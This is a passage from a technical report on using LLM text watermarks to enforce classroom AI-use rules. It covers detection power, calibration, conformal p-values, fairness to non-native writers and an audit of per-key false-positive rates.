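The second row compares two instructions that both leave most of the essay unchanged. Allowing the model to rewrite awkward sentences gives it more freedom in only a few places. The starting draft can easily matter more than the instruction, so permitted correction of a draft full of grammatical errors may leave a stronger watermark than forbidden polishing of a fluent one.

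The last two rows have the same violation as the first, and their expanded essays are marked at least as strongly. But the compliant essays now have strong marks too, because revising for logic or transitions gives the model real choices of wording. The cutoff therefore has to rise, and many expanded essays no longer exceed it.

### Writing a rule that the test can enforce

Full expansion is the heaviest violation in the study, and it is harder to detect when the guideline permits more than grammar correction. With Gumbel-max, the power against expansion under a grammar-only rule is 99.9 percent for Phi and 91.0 percent for Qwen. The figures are 98.4 and 77.8 percent if the model may also rewrite awkward sentences, and 91.6 and 48.2 percent if students may ask for clearer paragraphs. They are 85.8 and 21.6 percent if students may ask for help with logical flow, 72.8 and 28.1 percent for readability,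 and 67.8 and 12.3 percent for transitions.

Low power also makes a flag less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are forbidden expansions and the other 900 are compliant. Under the grammar-only rule with Phi and Gumbel-max, the test would flag all or nearly all of the expansions and, at the measured FPR of 3.4 percent, about 31 compliant essays. About three quarters of the flags would be correct. If the rule permits transition polishing and the students use Qwen, the test would flag about 12 expansions and 27 compliant essays. More than two thirds of the flagged essays would then be compliant, even though the FPR is slightly lower, at 3.0 percent.

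An enforceable guideline therefore permits only help that leaves the model little choice of wording, and forbids only help that leaves it a lot. A teacher can enforce "AI may correct grammar but may not write content" with a watermark, but has to rely on drafts or trust for "AI may correct grammar but may not smooth awkward sentences." A language teacher might instead want students to get AI advice on their logic but correct their own grammar. That rule is hard to enforce for a different reason, which is that models correct grammar without being asked. Xie and colleagues found that when a guideline permitted revising logical flow, grammar-level help was practically undetectable as a violation.

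In Xie and colleagues' results with Phi, the prompts for clarity within paragraphs and for logical flow changed essays much less than the prompts for readability and transitions, so permitting them reduced the test's power less. This is good news for teachers who want to encourage AI help with reasoning. The order is hard to guess from the prompts' wording. Xie and colleagues suggest working out such detection boundaries before choosing a guideline. A teacher with old essays could do this by running them through the model with both the permitted and the forbidden requests and comparing the scores.

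### Gumbel-max against green and red lists

With Phi, Gumbel-max gave higher power than the green and red lists in every comparison, and the difference grew as the rule became looser. With Qwen, the difference was small or absent under the looser rules. This may be because the two schemes turn entropy into evidence differently.

A green-list detector uses only the colour of each token. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the chance of green levels off at 0.88 however many good candidates the model has. The Gumbel-max detector has no such ceiling. It adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) also uses this score. In text written without the key, the score's mean and standard deviation are both 1 per token. When the model has many candidates, the chosen token's r is the largest of many random numbers and lies close to 1, so the score keeps rising with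 the number of candidates.

When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, Gumbel-max raises the expected score by 0.5 standard deviations per token and the green list raises it by 0.38. With ten equally likely tokens, Gumbel-max raises it by 1.9 and the green list by 0.72. Gumbel-max's advantage is therefore larger when entropy is higher. This would fit its large advantage with Phi and small advantage with Qwen if Phi's expansions are more varied.

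Part of the difference comes from the choice of δ. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, answer general questions and tested the first 100 tokens of each answer against human answers. With δ at 0.5, the green-list detector classified 58.0 percent of the texts correctly, little better than guessing. It reached 80.6 percent with δ at 2 and 90.2 percent with δ at 3, almost the same as the 90.4 percent for Gumbel-max. However, a higher δ also distorts the model's word choices more.

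Hand editing affects Gumbel-max watermarks more predictably than green lists. If a student replaces one of the model's words, the new word is one that Gumbel-max did not select at that position, and Ye shows that its r tends to be lower than it would be by chance. Each replacement therefore tends to make the text look slightly less marked than human writing at that point. With green lists, a replacement can have this effect or the opposite one.

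### Why models differ

The full results from Xie and colleagues only partly support their suggestion that Qwen gives lower power because its text is less varied. Under the grammar-only rule with Gumbel-max, the power against logical-flow revision was 67.6 percent with Qwen and 61.7 percent with Phi, and against transition polishing it was 79.7 and 79.2 percent. The test evidently distinguishes Qwen's revisions from its grammar corrections quite well. It detects Qwen's expansions less well than Phi's, and they appear to produce a signal not much stronger than Qwen's revisions do, which would explain why power drops sharply once the teacher permits revision. The comparison between models is also slightly uneven, because each model's edits determined which essays counted as clear violations.

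Other experiments support the general link between models and entropy. In a 2025 study of rephrasing, Fernandez and colleagues found that larger models preserved a text's meaning better but left weaker marks. Gemma 3 models of every size wrote with such low entropy that they almost never produced a strong mark. The gap between smaller and larger models was widest when they rewrote short computer programs with Gumbel-max at a high temperature of 1.4. The median watermark p-value was 0.005 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.36 with the 70-billion version, about what text with hardly any mark would give.

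Bahri and Wieting point to post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It lowers entropy and so weakens watermarks. Even within one model, detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate on the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy than on the fifth with the highest. Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B are both small models. If large commercial models have entropy as low when they edit essays as the large Llama model had with code, the power in real classrooms could be well below the figures in the table.

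Detection also varies with the model's temperature and the language of the text. When Fernandez and colleagues had a Llama model paraphrase English Wikipedia articles, the median p-value was 0.015 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.00015 at 1.0. For French articles at a temperature of 0.8, the median was 0.15. The classroom study used a temperature of 0.7. A teacher normally can't control the temperature of a commercial chatbot and may not know what it is.

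### A class that uses several models

So far every student has used the same model. In a real class, let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of violators who use each model, and β₁, β₂ and so on the test's power for each. The overall power is the weighted average

β = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + …

Consider three models. Models A and B come from one company and share a key and a detector, but A leaves a strong mark and B a weak one. Model C has no watermark. (A model with another company's key would look just like C to this detector.) Each essay has 300 tokens, γ is 0.5, and the count of green tokens varies around its average with a standard deviation of 8.66. The averages are invented for the example:

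| Help used | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grammar correction | 161 | 153 | 150 |
| Forbidden expansion | 189 | 172 | 150 |

Suppose the teacher calibrates on a large set of essays corrected by A. A cutoff of about 175 green tokens flags 5 percent of them. At that cutoff, the power is 94 percent for expansions by A, 35 percent for those by B and 0.2 percent for those by C. If half of the violators use A, 30 percent use B and 20 percent use C, the overall power is 58 percent.

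Model C adds almost nothing to this figure. The test flags violations involving C exactly as often as it flags essays that students wrote alone, so the few it flags are false detections of the watermark in essays by students who did break the rule.

The weights describe violators, who may choose their tools differently from the rest of the class. If violators learn that C has no watermark and 70 percent of them switch to it, leaving 20 percent with A and 10 percent with B, the overall power falls to 23 percent even though the detector and cutoff are the same.

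The teacher cannot infer the weights from the number of flags. Ye studied a similar problem, estimating what share of a collection came from one watermarked model after users had edited the texts. Without assumptions about the editing, any share above a certain minimum, even 100 percent, is consistent with the data, because a heavily edited text looks human. Even with such assumptions, the bounds were about 14 to 38 percent when the true share was 20 percent.

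### When the calibration essays come from a different model

Xie and colleagues always calibrated and tested with the same model. They note that this may be impractical for a teacher because there are so many models on the market, but they did not measure what happens when the calibration and test models differ. In the three-model example, the cutoff drops from about 175 green tokens to 167 if the teacher calibrates on essays corrected by B.

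| Share of essays flagged | Model A | Model B | Model C | All (50/30/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, calibrated on A | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Compliant, calibrated on B | 24% | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| Violations, calibrated on A | 94% | 35% | 0.2% | 58% |
| Violations, calibrated on B | 99% | 71% | 2% | 71% |

Calibrating on the weakly marked model raises the power, but nearly a quarter of the students who used A for permitted corrections would be falsely accused, almost five times the intended rate. Calibrating on the strongly marked model keeps false accusations within that rate for users of either model, but misses about two thirds of the violations committed with B.

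Calibrating on a mix of the three models, in the proportions that compliant students use them, brings the overall FPR back to 5 percent. But the test would flag about 9 percent of compliant students who used A and 1 percent of those who used B, so a student's risk of a false accusation would depend on their choice of model, which the guideline treats as irrelevant.

The closest later measurement is a simulation by Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, of a scheme in which candidate tokens compete on keyed scores. The detector classifies a text as unmarked if it falls below a cutoff, which they set so that about 10 percent of marked, unedited texts would fall below it. After they replaced 15 percent of the tokens at random, between 80 and 99.8 percent of the marked texts fell below the cutoff.

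Here the new texts had weaker marks than the calibration texts, whereas the texts by students who used A had stronger ones. In both cases, texts that satisfy the null hypothesis end up in the tail of the calibration scores, so the promised error rate no longer applies. The simulation shows that a modest change in the texts can raise the error rate from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. Because it used artificial token probabilities, it gives little indication of how large the error would be between two real chatbots.

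The mismatch can also arise without anyone changing tools. Delbianco and colleagues list model updates among the events that can break exchangeability, and Dao and colleagues warn that even seemingly benign shifts can do so. If a company replaces B with a more strongly watermarked version halfway through the term, the old calibration essays will have come from the wrong model. Delbianco and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for each model version, group of settings and expected degree of editing, and reporting "inconclusive" for any text outside the calibrated range.

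A teacher who has calibration sets for models A and B, but does not know which model a student used, can compute a conformal p-value against each set and flag the essay only if both values are at or below 0.05. A compliant student used one of the two models, and the p-value for that model has at most a 5 percent chance of being this low. Requiring the other p-value to be low as well cannot raise the chance of a false flag. In the example, this rule amounts to using A's cutoff for everyone, so the power for B stays at 35 percent.

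Naming the permitted tool in the guideline is simpler. If students may correct their grammar with A and no other model, all compliant AI help comes from A, and the teacher needs only one calibration set, renewed each time A is updated. A student who uses B or C breaks the rule, but the test will seldom detect it.

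## Small classes and non-native writers: when few comparable essays exist

Even when every student uses the same model, a teacher may not have the 19 comparable essays needed for a test at the 0.05 level. Xie and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of regular courses at American universities have fewer than ten students, and a seminar teacher who writes a new question each year has no earlier answers to it. A large class can also have too few comparable essays if only a few students write in a second language, because the same permitted correction leaves a stronger mark in their essays. Xie and colleagues adapt the conformal p-value to each situation.

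### Borrowing essays from other assignments

The seminar teacher may still have essays on other questions, but pooling them into one calibration set is risky because essays on the same question tend to resemble each other. One question may invite quotations, which leave the model little to correct, while another draws long and clumsy sentences. If the largest past class answered an easy question, its essays would dominate the ranking.

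Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replace ordinary exchangeability with a hierarchical version, which requires whole groups to be exchangeable with one another and observations to be exchangeable within each group. Xie and colleagues take this to mean, for a teacher, that the assignments had similar prerequisites and goals and that students worked on them individually. The condition fails if, for example, the teacher assigns longer essays every year, because compliant essays on the newest assignment would tend to have the strongest watermarks.

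Suppose there are K past assignments, and let F₁(s) be the share of essays on the first one whose watermark p-value is s or lower, F₂(s) the share on the second, and so on. The hierarchical conformal p-value of a new essay is

û_hier(s) = (1 + F₁(s) + F₂(s) + … + F_K(s)) / (K + 1)

Take three past assignments and the essay from the earlier examples, with a watermark p-value of 0.012.

| Past assignment | Essays | Essays at or below 0.012 | Share |
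|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The hierarchical p-value is (1 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.50)/4 = 0.425. Pooling all 27 essays would give (1 + 5)/28, or about 0.21. The two values differ because the hierarchical method gives each assignment the same total weight, so one essay from C counts as much as ten from A.

To see why this limits false accusations, suppose the teacher had every compliant essay on the new assignment. The new essay would then be like one drawn by choosing an assignment at random and then an essay at random from it, so it would have at most a 5 percent chance of being among the most strongly marked 5 percent, by weight. The teacher has only the one new essay, so the 1 in the formula counts the entire new assignment as marked at least as strongly as that essay, which can only raise the p-value.

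With three assignments, the lowest possible p-value is 1/4, even if no past essay has a watermark as strong as the new one's. With K assignments it is 1/(K + 1), so a test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 assignments, however many essays each contains. A teacher with 60 essays, ten on each of six assignments, can never flag anyone at that level because the lowest possible p-value is 1/7.

The method is also very cautious when it has barely enough groups. With 19 assignments of ten essays each, the test flags a new essay only if its watermark is stronger than those of all 190. If the assignments do not actually differ, this happens to one compliant essay in 191, about 0.5 percent instead of the intended 5. The test will also miss many violations. Lee and colleagues prove that, if no two groups share a score, the false positive rate with K groups lies between α − 2/(K + 1) and α. At α =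 0.05, the lower limit is above zero only with at least 40 assignments, and with 99 it is 3 percent.

A simpler remedy is to pick one essay at random from each assignment and use the ordinary conformal p-value. Dunn and colleagues proposed this approach, and Lee and colleagues compared it with their own on artificial data, using 50 groups of five observations for calibration and an intended error rate of 20 percent. Both methods came close on average, at 19.5 and 18.7 percent. But the rate varied much more between simulated datasets when only one observation per group was kept, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points against 3.1. Both methods still need 19 assignments.

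The guarantee applies to the average FPR across assignments as well as students. If one assignment in ten had an FPR of 30 percent and the rest 2 percent, the average would be 4.8 percent and the guarantee would hold. But in a seminar of 12 students who all complied, the 30 percent assignment would produce about three or four false accusations at once. A teacher who sees several flags on a new question should therefore check whether the question caused them before suspecting the students.

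### The test on the LOCNESS essays

Xie and colleagues tried the hierarchical test on LOCNESS, a collection of essays by British and American students writing in their first language. They used 385 essays on 273 topics, cut to between 250 and 400 words. They set aside 200 essays for calibration, used 30, 50 or all of them, and tested on the other 185. In one run that permitted grammar correction and used all 200 calibration essays, the test flagged 8 of the 185 compliant essays (4.32 percent). The average rates followed much the same pattern as for the standard test.

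With 30 calibration essays, the hierarchical test had lower power than the standard test had on the TOEFL essays. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the grouping, but the loss may come partly from differences between the essays. The two sets had different writers, and for the heaviest violation, only the TOEFL prompt gave the model the exam question.

The data were also a fairly easy test of the method. Of the 385 essays, 214 were the only one on their topic, and the other 171 covered 59 topics, about three each. When every group contains a single essay, the hierarchical formula becomes the ordinary one. A seminar teacher is more likely to have eight or ten essays on each of a few questions, where the method is weakest. The researchers also split the collection by essay rather than by topic, so some test essays probably shared a topic with calibration essays, whereas essays from a new assignment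 would not.

### Why the same correction leaves a stronger mark

When a model corrects grammar, it makes real choices only where it changes something, so an essay with more errors gives the watermark more chances to add green tokens. Suppose two students each ask a model to correct the grammar in a 300-token essay, as the policy permits, and each choice has a 0.8 chance of producing a green token instead of 0.5. Then 10 choices add 3 green tokens on average, and 40 choices add 12. With the usual standard deviation of 8.66, the essay with 10 choices has about a 10 percent chance of a watermark p-value below 0.05, and the essay with 40 has about a 40 percent chance.

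Xie and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave the LOCNESS essays and 200 TOEFL essays the same grammar-correction prompt. The model changed more of the wording in the non-native writers' essays, which had markedly lower watermark p-values. Length does not explain the gap, because the LOCNESS essays were longer (355 words on average against 321), which should have made their watermarks stronger. Exam conditions may explain part of it, since people make slips in an exam that they would normally correct. In *Silent Discrimination*, a related project on 1,500 TOEFL essays, Xie calls such biases "digital accents".

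If most students in a class are native speakers, most essays in its calibration set will be theirs, and the resulting cutoff can flag too many compliant essays by non-native students. This does not happen under every guideline. With the Qwen model, the Gumbel-max watermark and readability edits permitted, a cutoff based almost entirely on native speakers' essays flagged only 2.2 percent of compliant non-native essays. The reason may be that a model asked for readable prose rewrites fluent essays as much as clumsy ones.

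### Weighting the majority's essays

Calibrating only on non-native essays would solve the problem if the teacher had enough of them, but with only 5 or 15 essays, a test at the 0.05 level cannot flag anyone. Xie and colleagues therefore keep all the essays but give more weight to scores that are common among non-native writers, using a method that Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019.

Let p(s) be the density of watermark scores in the whole calibration set, meaning how thickly the scores cluster around s, and let q(s) be the density among compliant non-native writers. The ratio r(s) = q(s)/p(s) is the weight of a score. The weighted conformal p-value of a non-native student's essay is

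û_w(s) = (sum of r(sᵢ) over calibration scores ≤ s, plus r(s)) / (sum of all r(sᵢ), plus r(s))

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula. Suppose there are 99 calibration essays and two of them have scores at or below the new one. The unweighted p-value is 3/100, and the test flags the essay. Now suppose that scores this low are three times as common among non-native writers as in the whole set. The two essays and the new one then each get a weight of 3. The calibration weights average about 1, so they add up to about 99. The p-value becomes (6 + 3)/(99 + 3), or about 0.09, and the essay passes.

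The guarantee holds if the ratio is correct, but the teacher has to estimate it. Xie and colleagues estimate p by replacing each score with a small bell curve and adding the curves together. To obtain q, they then slide and stretch the result in one of two ways. The mean shift slides it by the difference between the average non-native score and the average of the whole set. The quantile shift lines up the low ends of the two distributions, where the strong watermarks are. With 30 non-native essays, it matches the scores that cut off the lowest 5 percent of each set, and with 15, the lowest 10 percent. With 5, it matches the lowest non-native score to the score that cuts off the lowest 20 percent of the whole set.

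The study combined all 385 LOCNESS essays with 5, 15 or 30 TOEFL essays and tested the cutoff on other TOEFL essays. The table gives the share of compliant non-native essays flagged when the guideline permitted grammar correction and the model was Phi. The target was 5 percent.

| Watermark | Non-native calibration essays | Non-native only | All pooled, unweighted | Weighted, quantile shift | Weighted, mean shift |
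|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green/red lists | 5 | 0% | 8.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Green/red lists | 15 | 0% | 8.8% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Green/red lists | 30 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Gumbel-max | 5 | 0% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| Gumbel-max | 15 | 0% | 12.7% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Gumbel-max | 30 | 3.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

Weighting removes much of the excess but reduces power somewhat. With green and red lists and 5 non-native essays, the pooled test caught 54.9 percent of the essays in which the model had also rewritten awkward sentences. The quantile shift reduced this to 40.1 percent and the mean shift to 49.0. Power against full expansion barely fell, from 99.9 percent to 99.5 with the quantile shift and 99.8 with the mean shift. When the guideline permitted transition polishing, power against expansion fell much more, from 70.1 percent to 46.7 with the quantile shift and 61.2 with the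 mean shift.

### How far the weighted test can be trusted

A teacher who knew q exactly would not need the native essays, because q alone determines the score that only 5 percent of compliant non-native essays fall below. The native essays supply only the shape of the curve, and the five non-native essays determine its position. If two of the five come from unusually fluent writers, the curve will sit too far towards weak marks and the test will flag too many compliant students.

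The published rates show this weakness even after averaging over eight exam questions and five random draws for each. For Phi, Xie and colleagues report 72 weighted false-positive rates, one for each combination of six guidelines, two watermarks, three sample sizes and two ways of estimating q. Of these, 51 exceed 5 percent, and the highest is 10.1 percent. With Gumbel-max, 15 non-native essays and logical-flow revision permitted, the mean shift gave a rate of 8.6 percent, compared with 8.0 percent without weighting. A single teacher with one draw of five essays could get a much higher false-positive rate than any of these averages. Xie and colleagues expect better estimates where teachers have more information about their students, and note that the error in the guarantee depends on the error in the ratio.

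The test can also fail when the watermark is very strong. An essay written entirely by the model may score far below every calibration essay, where both density estimates are close to zero and their ratio is unreliable. With 390 calibration essays, a ratio above about 20 would by itself raise the new essay's p-value above 0.05, so the test would miss the most blatant violation in the class. The high power against full expansion under the grammar-only rule suggests that this seldom happened there, but a teacher should check for it.

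With 30 non-native essays, weighting catches 47.5 percent of the awkward-sentence violations with the quantile shift, while using those essays alone catches 31.9 percent. But weighting also flags 6.2 percent of compliant students instead of 3.0. A department that can collect nine more essays, for a total of 39, is better off using only non-native essays, because that test would then flag exactly 5 percent of compliant students on average and requires no density estimate. Weighting is mainly useful to a department that has 10 such essays and cannot get more.

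### Should non-native writers have their own cutoff?

When a single cutoff applies to everyone, two students who make the same permitted request of the same model can face different risks of a false accusation. In the green-list experiment with 5 non-native essays, the risk was 8.8 percent for non-native writers and should be about 5 percent for native writers, who supplied nearly all the calibration essays. The gap was wider with Gumbel-max. The guideline sets no limit on how many mistakes a student may make before asking for corrections, so it doesn't justify the difference.

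Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Long's main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not rearrested, 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had been rated higher risk. Yet black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested. The gap arose because the groups had different overall rates of rearrest. Equalising the false-positive rates would mean detaining some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same estimated risk.

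This argument supports separate watermark cutoffs for native and non-native writers, because the same p-value can correspond to different probabilities of a violation in the two groups. Suppose that 10 percent of students in each group break the rule, and that 60 percent of their essays reach a certain watermark strength. If 2 percent of compliant native essays and 6 percent of compliant non-native essays also reach it, the probability that an essay with such a watermark is a violation is 77 percent for a native student and 53 percent for a non-native student. Long gives a similar example in which body weight is used to predict height. A woman who weighs 120 pounds is probably taller than a man of the same weight, so using one weight cutoff for both would be a mistake.

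Long's standard requires cutoffs at which flagged students are equally likely to be guilty in every group. Setting them requires knowing how often each group breaks the rule, which teachers don't know. Such cutoffs would also treat students as more suspect because others in their group had broken the rule. Equalizing false-positive rates is more workable here because it requires only compliant essays from each group.

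The stronger objection to separate cutoffs is that the teacher must know who is a non-native writer. The study's essays came from two labelled collections, but students in a class would have to declare their first language, and anyone planning to break the rule would gain by claiming to be non-native. The label is also a poor guide to how much the model has to correct, which is what affects the watermark. A native speaker with dyslexia may need many more corrections than a bilingual student who writes almost faultlessly.

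A department with enough non-native essays can avoid labelling students as native or non-native writers by applying the cutoff from those essays to everyone. Where non-native essays have the stronger watermarks, this keeps the average FPR at or below 5 percent for both groups, but more violations by native writers go undetected. If the teacher has something a flagged student wrote under supervision, running it through the permitted correction also gives a rough idea of how strong a watermark to expect from that student.

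### Detectors that have no key

Classifier-based detectors, which rely on a text's style, can wrongly flag essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, published by Liang and colleagues in 2023. Seven detectors classified more than half of a set of TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports that the detectors flagged an average of 61 percent of the 91 TOEFL essays. The misclassified essays had more predictable wording, which such detectors associate with AI. When ChatGPT made the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged the essays less often.

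In a watermark test, a non-native writer who uses no AI faces only the ordinary risk of a low p-value by chance. Accepting permitted help adds to that risk, and the added risk grows with the amount of help the essay needs.

Later evidence on classifiers is mixed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. *A flag is not a verdict* (2026) describes a study by Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt that included long papers written before 2019 by non-native graduate students. Three of the four detectors produced no false positives.

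*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the largest recent study, tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after professional human editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the detector. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered MAGE's from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, which shows that some detectors respond to polish as well as to authorship. The study has no native writers for comparison, so it cannot measure bias against non-native ones, and one author works for the editing company that supplied the data.

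*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows why better engineering cannot fully remove this problem. A detector's false-positive rate for a group is at least its power (the share of AI texts it catches) minus the total variation distance between that group's writing and AI text. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. If the distance is 0.4, a detector that catches 80 percent of AI texts must falsely flag at least 40 percent of that group's essays.

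This limit does not apply to students who use no AI, because the watermark test relies on a secret key rather than on style. The same inequality applies again once a guideline permits some help, but the test must then separate essays with permitted corrections from essays with forbidden edits, rather than human writing from AI text. The more the watermark signals in these two kinds of essay overlap for non-native writers, the more compliant students any effective test must flag. Garland recommends that universities audit false-positive rates for each group. With a watermark, they can do this before accusing anyone, by applying the permitted corrections to old essays from each group and counting how many the test flags.

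## An audit of 1,000 watermark keys: when the promised false-positive rate fails

In November 2026, Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 watermark keys and found that the promised false-positive rate (FPR) held on average, but not for many of the individual keys. The FPR is the share of texts written without the key that the test flags. At a threshold of 1 percent, the ordinary test should flag about one in a hundred texts by students who use no AI, whatever their style.

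### An average over keys and the key in use

The binomial calculation treats the text as fixed and the colours of its tokens as random, as if the company drew a new key for every text it tests. Real companies use one key for every text. Let F be the false-positive rate of one key on some population of texts. The usual theory limits the average of F over all possible keys, which statisticians call marginal validity. An accused person needs F to be low for the key in use, which is conditional validity.

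Dao and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented scheme in which 90 percent of keys never flag a human text and the other 10 percent flag a tenth of them. Averaged across keys, the FPR is 1 percent, as promised. But a company that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag one writer in ten for as long as it keeps that key.

*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) gives a cruder example. The key sorts the vocabulary into 100 classes at random, and the detector flags every text whose last token is in the first class. Any given text has a 1 in 100 chance of being flagged under a random key. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human texts, because most end with a full stop.

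Papers that propose watermarks often omit this distinction. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gumbel-max test, on which its own scheme builds, as providing "an exact false positive rate". The calculation treats the keyed numbers as random, so the rate is exact only as an average over random keys.

### How common word pairs spoil a key

If the green list depends only on the preceding token, the key determines whether "the" is green every time it follows "of". Every English text of reasonable length contains that pair, so the key raises the green count in all of them or in none.

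Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains 700 distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens, 60 of which occur in nearly every English text. With γ at 0.5, a key colours 30 of those 60 green on average. About one key in 40 colours 38 or more green, which adds at least eight green tokens to nearly every text compared with an average key. At a threshold set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, a key with 38 green pairs flags about 3.6 percent of human texts. The rate falls to 0.75 percent for a key with 30 green pairs and 0.1 percent for a key with 22. The average over all keys is still 1 percent, but about 18 percent of keys flag more than 1.5 percent of texts.

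These pairs recur from one text to the next, so counting each pair once per text, which fixes the problem of repeated phrases, does not help here. The resulting errors are also harder to recognise. A teacher who sees two flagged essays by the same student might put the chance of two false alarms at 1 in 10,000. With the 3.6 percent key, the chance is about 13 in 10,000, and higher still if the student has favourite phrases that the key colours green.

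Dao and colleagues give an explanation that covers most schemes. The detector's score amounts to an inner product ⟨a, b⟩, where the vector a depends only on the key and b only on the text. For a fixed key, the average score is ⟨a, m⟩, where m is the average of b over all texts of a given kind. This average score is zero across random keys, but it is positive for any key whose a points towards m, and the test then flags too many texts.

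### What the audit measured

The audit covered seven text watermarks and three image watermarks. The text came from 12 collections, including web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, court opinions, patents, emails, chat logs and Python code. Dao and colleagues took 10,000 texts from each, cut them to their first 1,000 tokens, and tested them with each of 1,000 random keys at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. To measure change over time, they used 10,000 texts for each year from one collection of web pages spanning 2013 to 2025.

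In the audit, a key counted as bad if it flagged more than 1.5 percent of the texts in a collection. A key with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would flag about 100 of 10,000 texts, with a standard deviation of 10, so its chance of reaching 150 by luck is below 0.1 percent.

The audit tested the corrected form of the green-list scheme, which uses exact binomial p-values and counts each pair once. Averaged over keys, its false-positive rate was between 0.84 and 0.90 percent on the 11 main collections, slightly below the promised rate. But 9.6 percent of its keys were bad on ordinary web text, and 14.7 percent were bad on patents, the worst collection. With a target of 5 percent, closer to what a teacher might use, 11.9 percent of keys flagged more than 7.5 percent of patents.

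Gumbel-max and TextSeal gave similar results, with up to 14.7 and 14.2 percent bad keys. GaussMark, which adds keyed noise to the model's weights instead of steering its word choices, shows most clearly that keys can be bad even when the average guarantee holds. For any text, its score follows an exact normal distribution over random keys, so the average guarantee needs no approximation. On chat logs, its average FPR was 0.99 percent, but 17.1 percent of its keys were bad.

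Most bad keys exceed the target FPR only moderately, but some have FPRs several times the target. Before choosing a key, a company can look for such keys by comparing candidates on unwatermarked text, as Fernandez and colleagues did with 50. Dao and colleagues recommend that designers publish the spread of FPRs over many keys and several kinds of text, since a single average hides it.

### Longer contexts

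A green list that depends on four preceding tokens should have fewer bad keys, because few sequences of five tokens occur in many different texts. Dao and colleagues tested this with a simplified green-list detector because the official software is too slow with more than one preceding token. The table gives the share of bad keys.

| Collection | Green list, one token | Gumbel-max, one token | Green list, four tokens | Gumbel-max, four tokens |
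|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia | 10.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Python code | 8.1% | 11.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Nemotron-CC, one topic cluster | 16.1% | 14.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

With four tokens instead of one, bad keys disappeared on ordinary prose. Some remained on code and on Nemotron-CC, a collection of web documents, because both contain licence notices and templates that repeat long phrases word for word. The average false-positive rate was the same with one token as with four, so averages alone would have shown neither the problem nor the improvement.

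When the green list depended on one preceding token, keys with high false-positive rates (FPRs) on one collection tended to have high FPRs on others, especially when the collections shared many phrases. The correlation between keys' FPRs on two collections averaged 0.34 with one preceding token and zero with four.

Longer contexts make the watermark easier to remove, because each edited word affects more scores, but the tradeoff looks favourable for essays. Xie and colleagues used four preceding tokens in their classroom experiments, so common English phrases should have had little effect on their results. Phrases that a whole class repeats can still raise the false-positive rate under some keys. Suppose 300-token essays all quote the same exam question, which accounts for 20 scored tokens. About one key in 50 colours at least 15 of them green. If exactly 15 are green, the ordinary test at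 0.05 flags about 13 percent of students who wrote without AI.

### Calibration on one kind of text

A company can correct for its key by running the detector on texts known to be free of the watermark and ranking each new text among them, with the same formula as the conformal p-value for compliant essays. Dao and colleagues calibrated each key separately in this way, using 10,000 web texts, and then tested the new thresholds on other web texts and on the remaining collections. The next table compares the results for the green-list scheme. Its last column covers SynthID, Google's watermark, with the detector that Dao and colleagues consider most likely to be in commercial use.

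| Collection | Bad green-list keys, theoretical threshold | Bad green-list keys, calibrated on web text | Average FPR of SynthID, calibrated on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 9.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia | 9.4% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Patents | 14.7% | 15.6% | 1.3% |
| Emails | 7.9% | 18.3% | 10.7% |
| European Parliament debates | 5.9% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| Python code | 7.5% | 23.8% | 34.1% |

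Calibration worked almost perfectly on new web text, but on most other collections it created more bad keys than it removed. It subtracts the key's surplus of green tokens on web text, which differs from the key's surplus on code, for example. If the two surpluses have the same variance across keys and a correlation of ρ, their difference has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the surplus on code alone. Calibration therefore reduces the spread only when ρ is above one half. The simplified experiment found a correlation of 0.34, which suggests that ρ is below one half for most pairs of collections, although that figure is for FPRs rather than surpluses.

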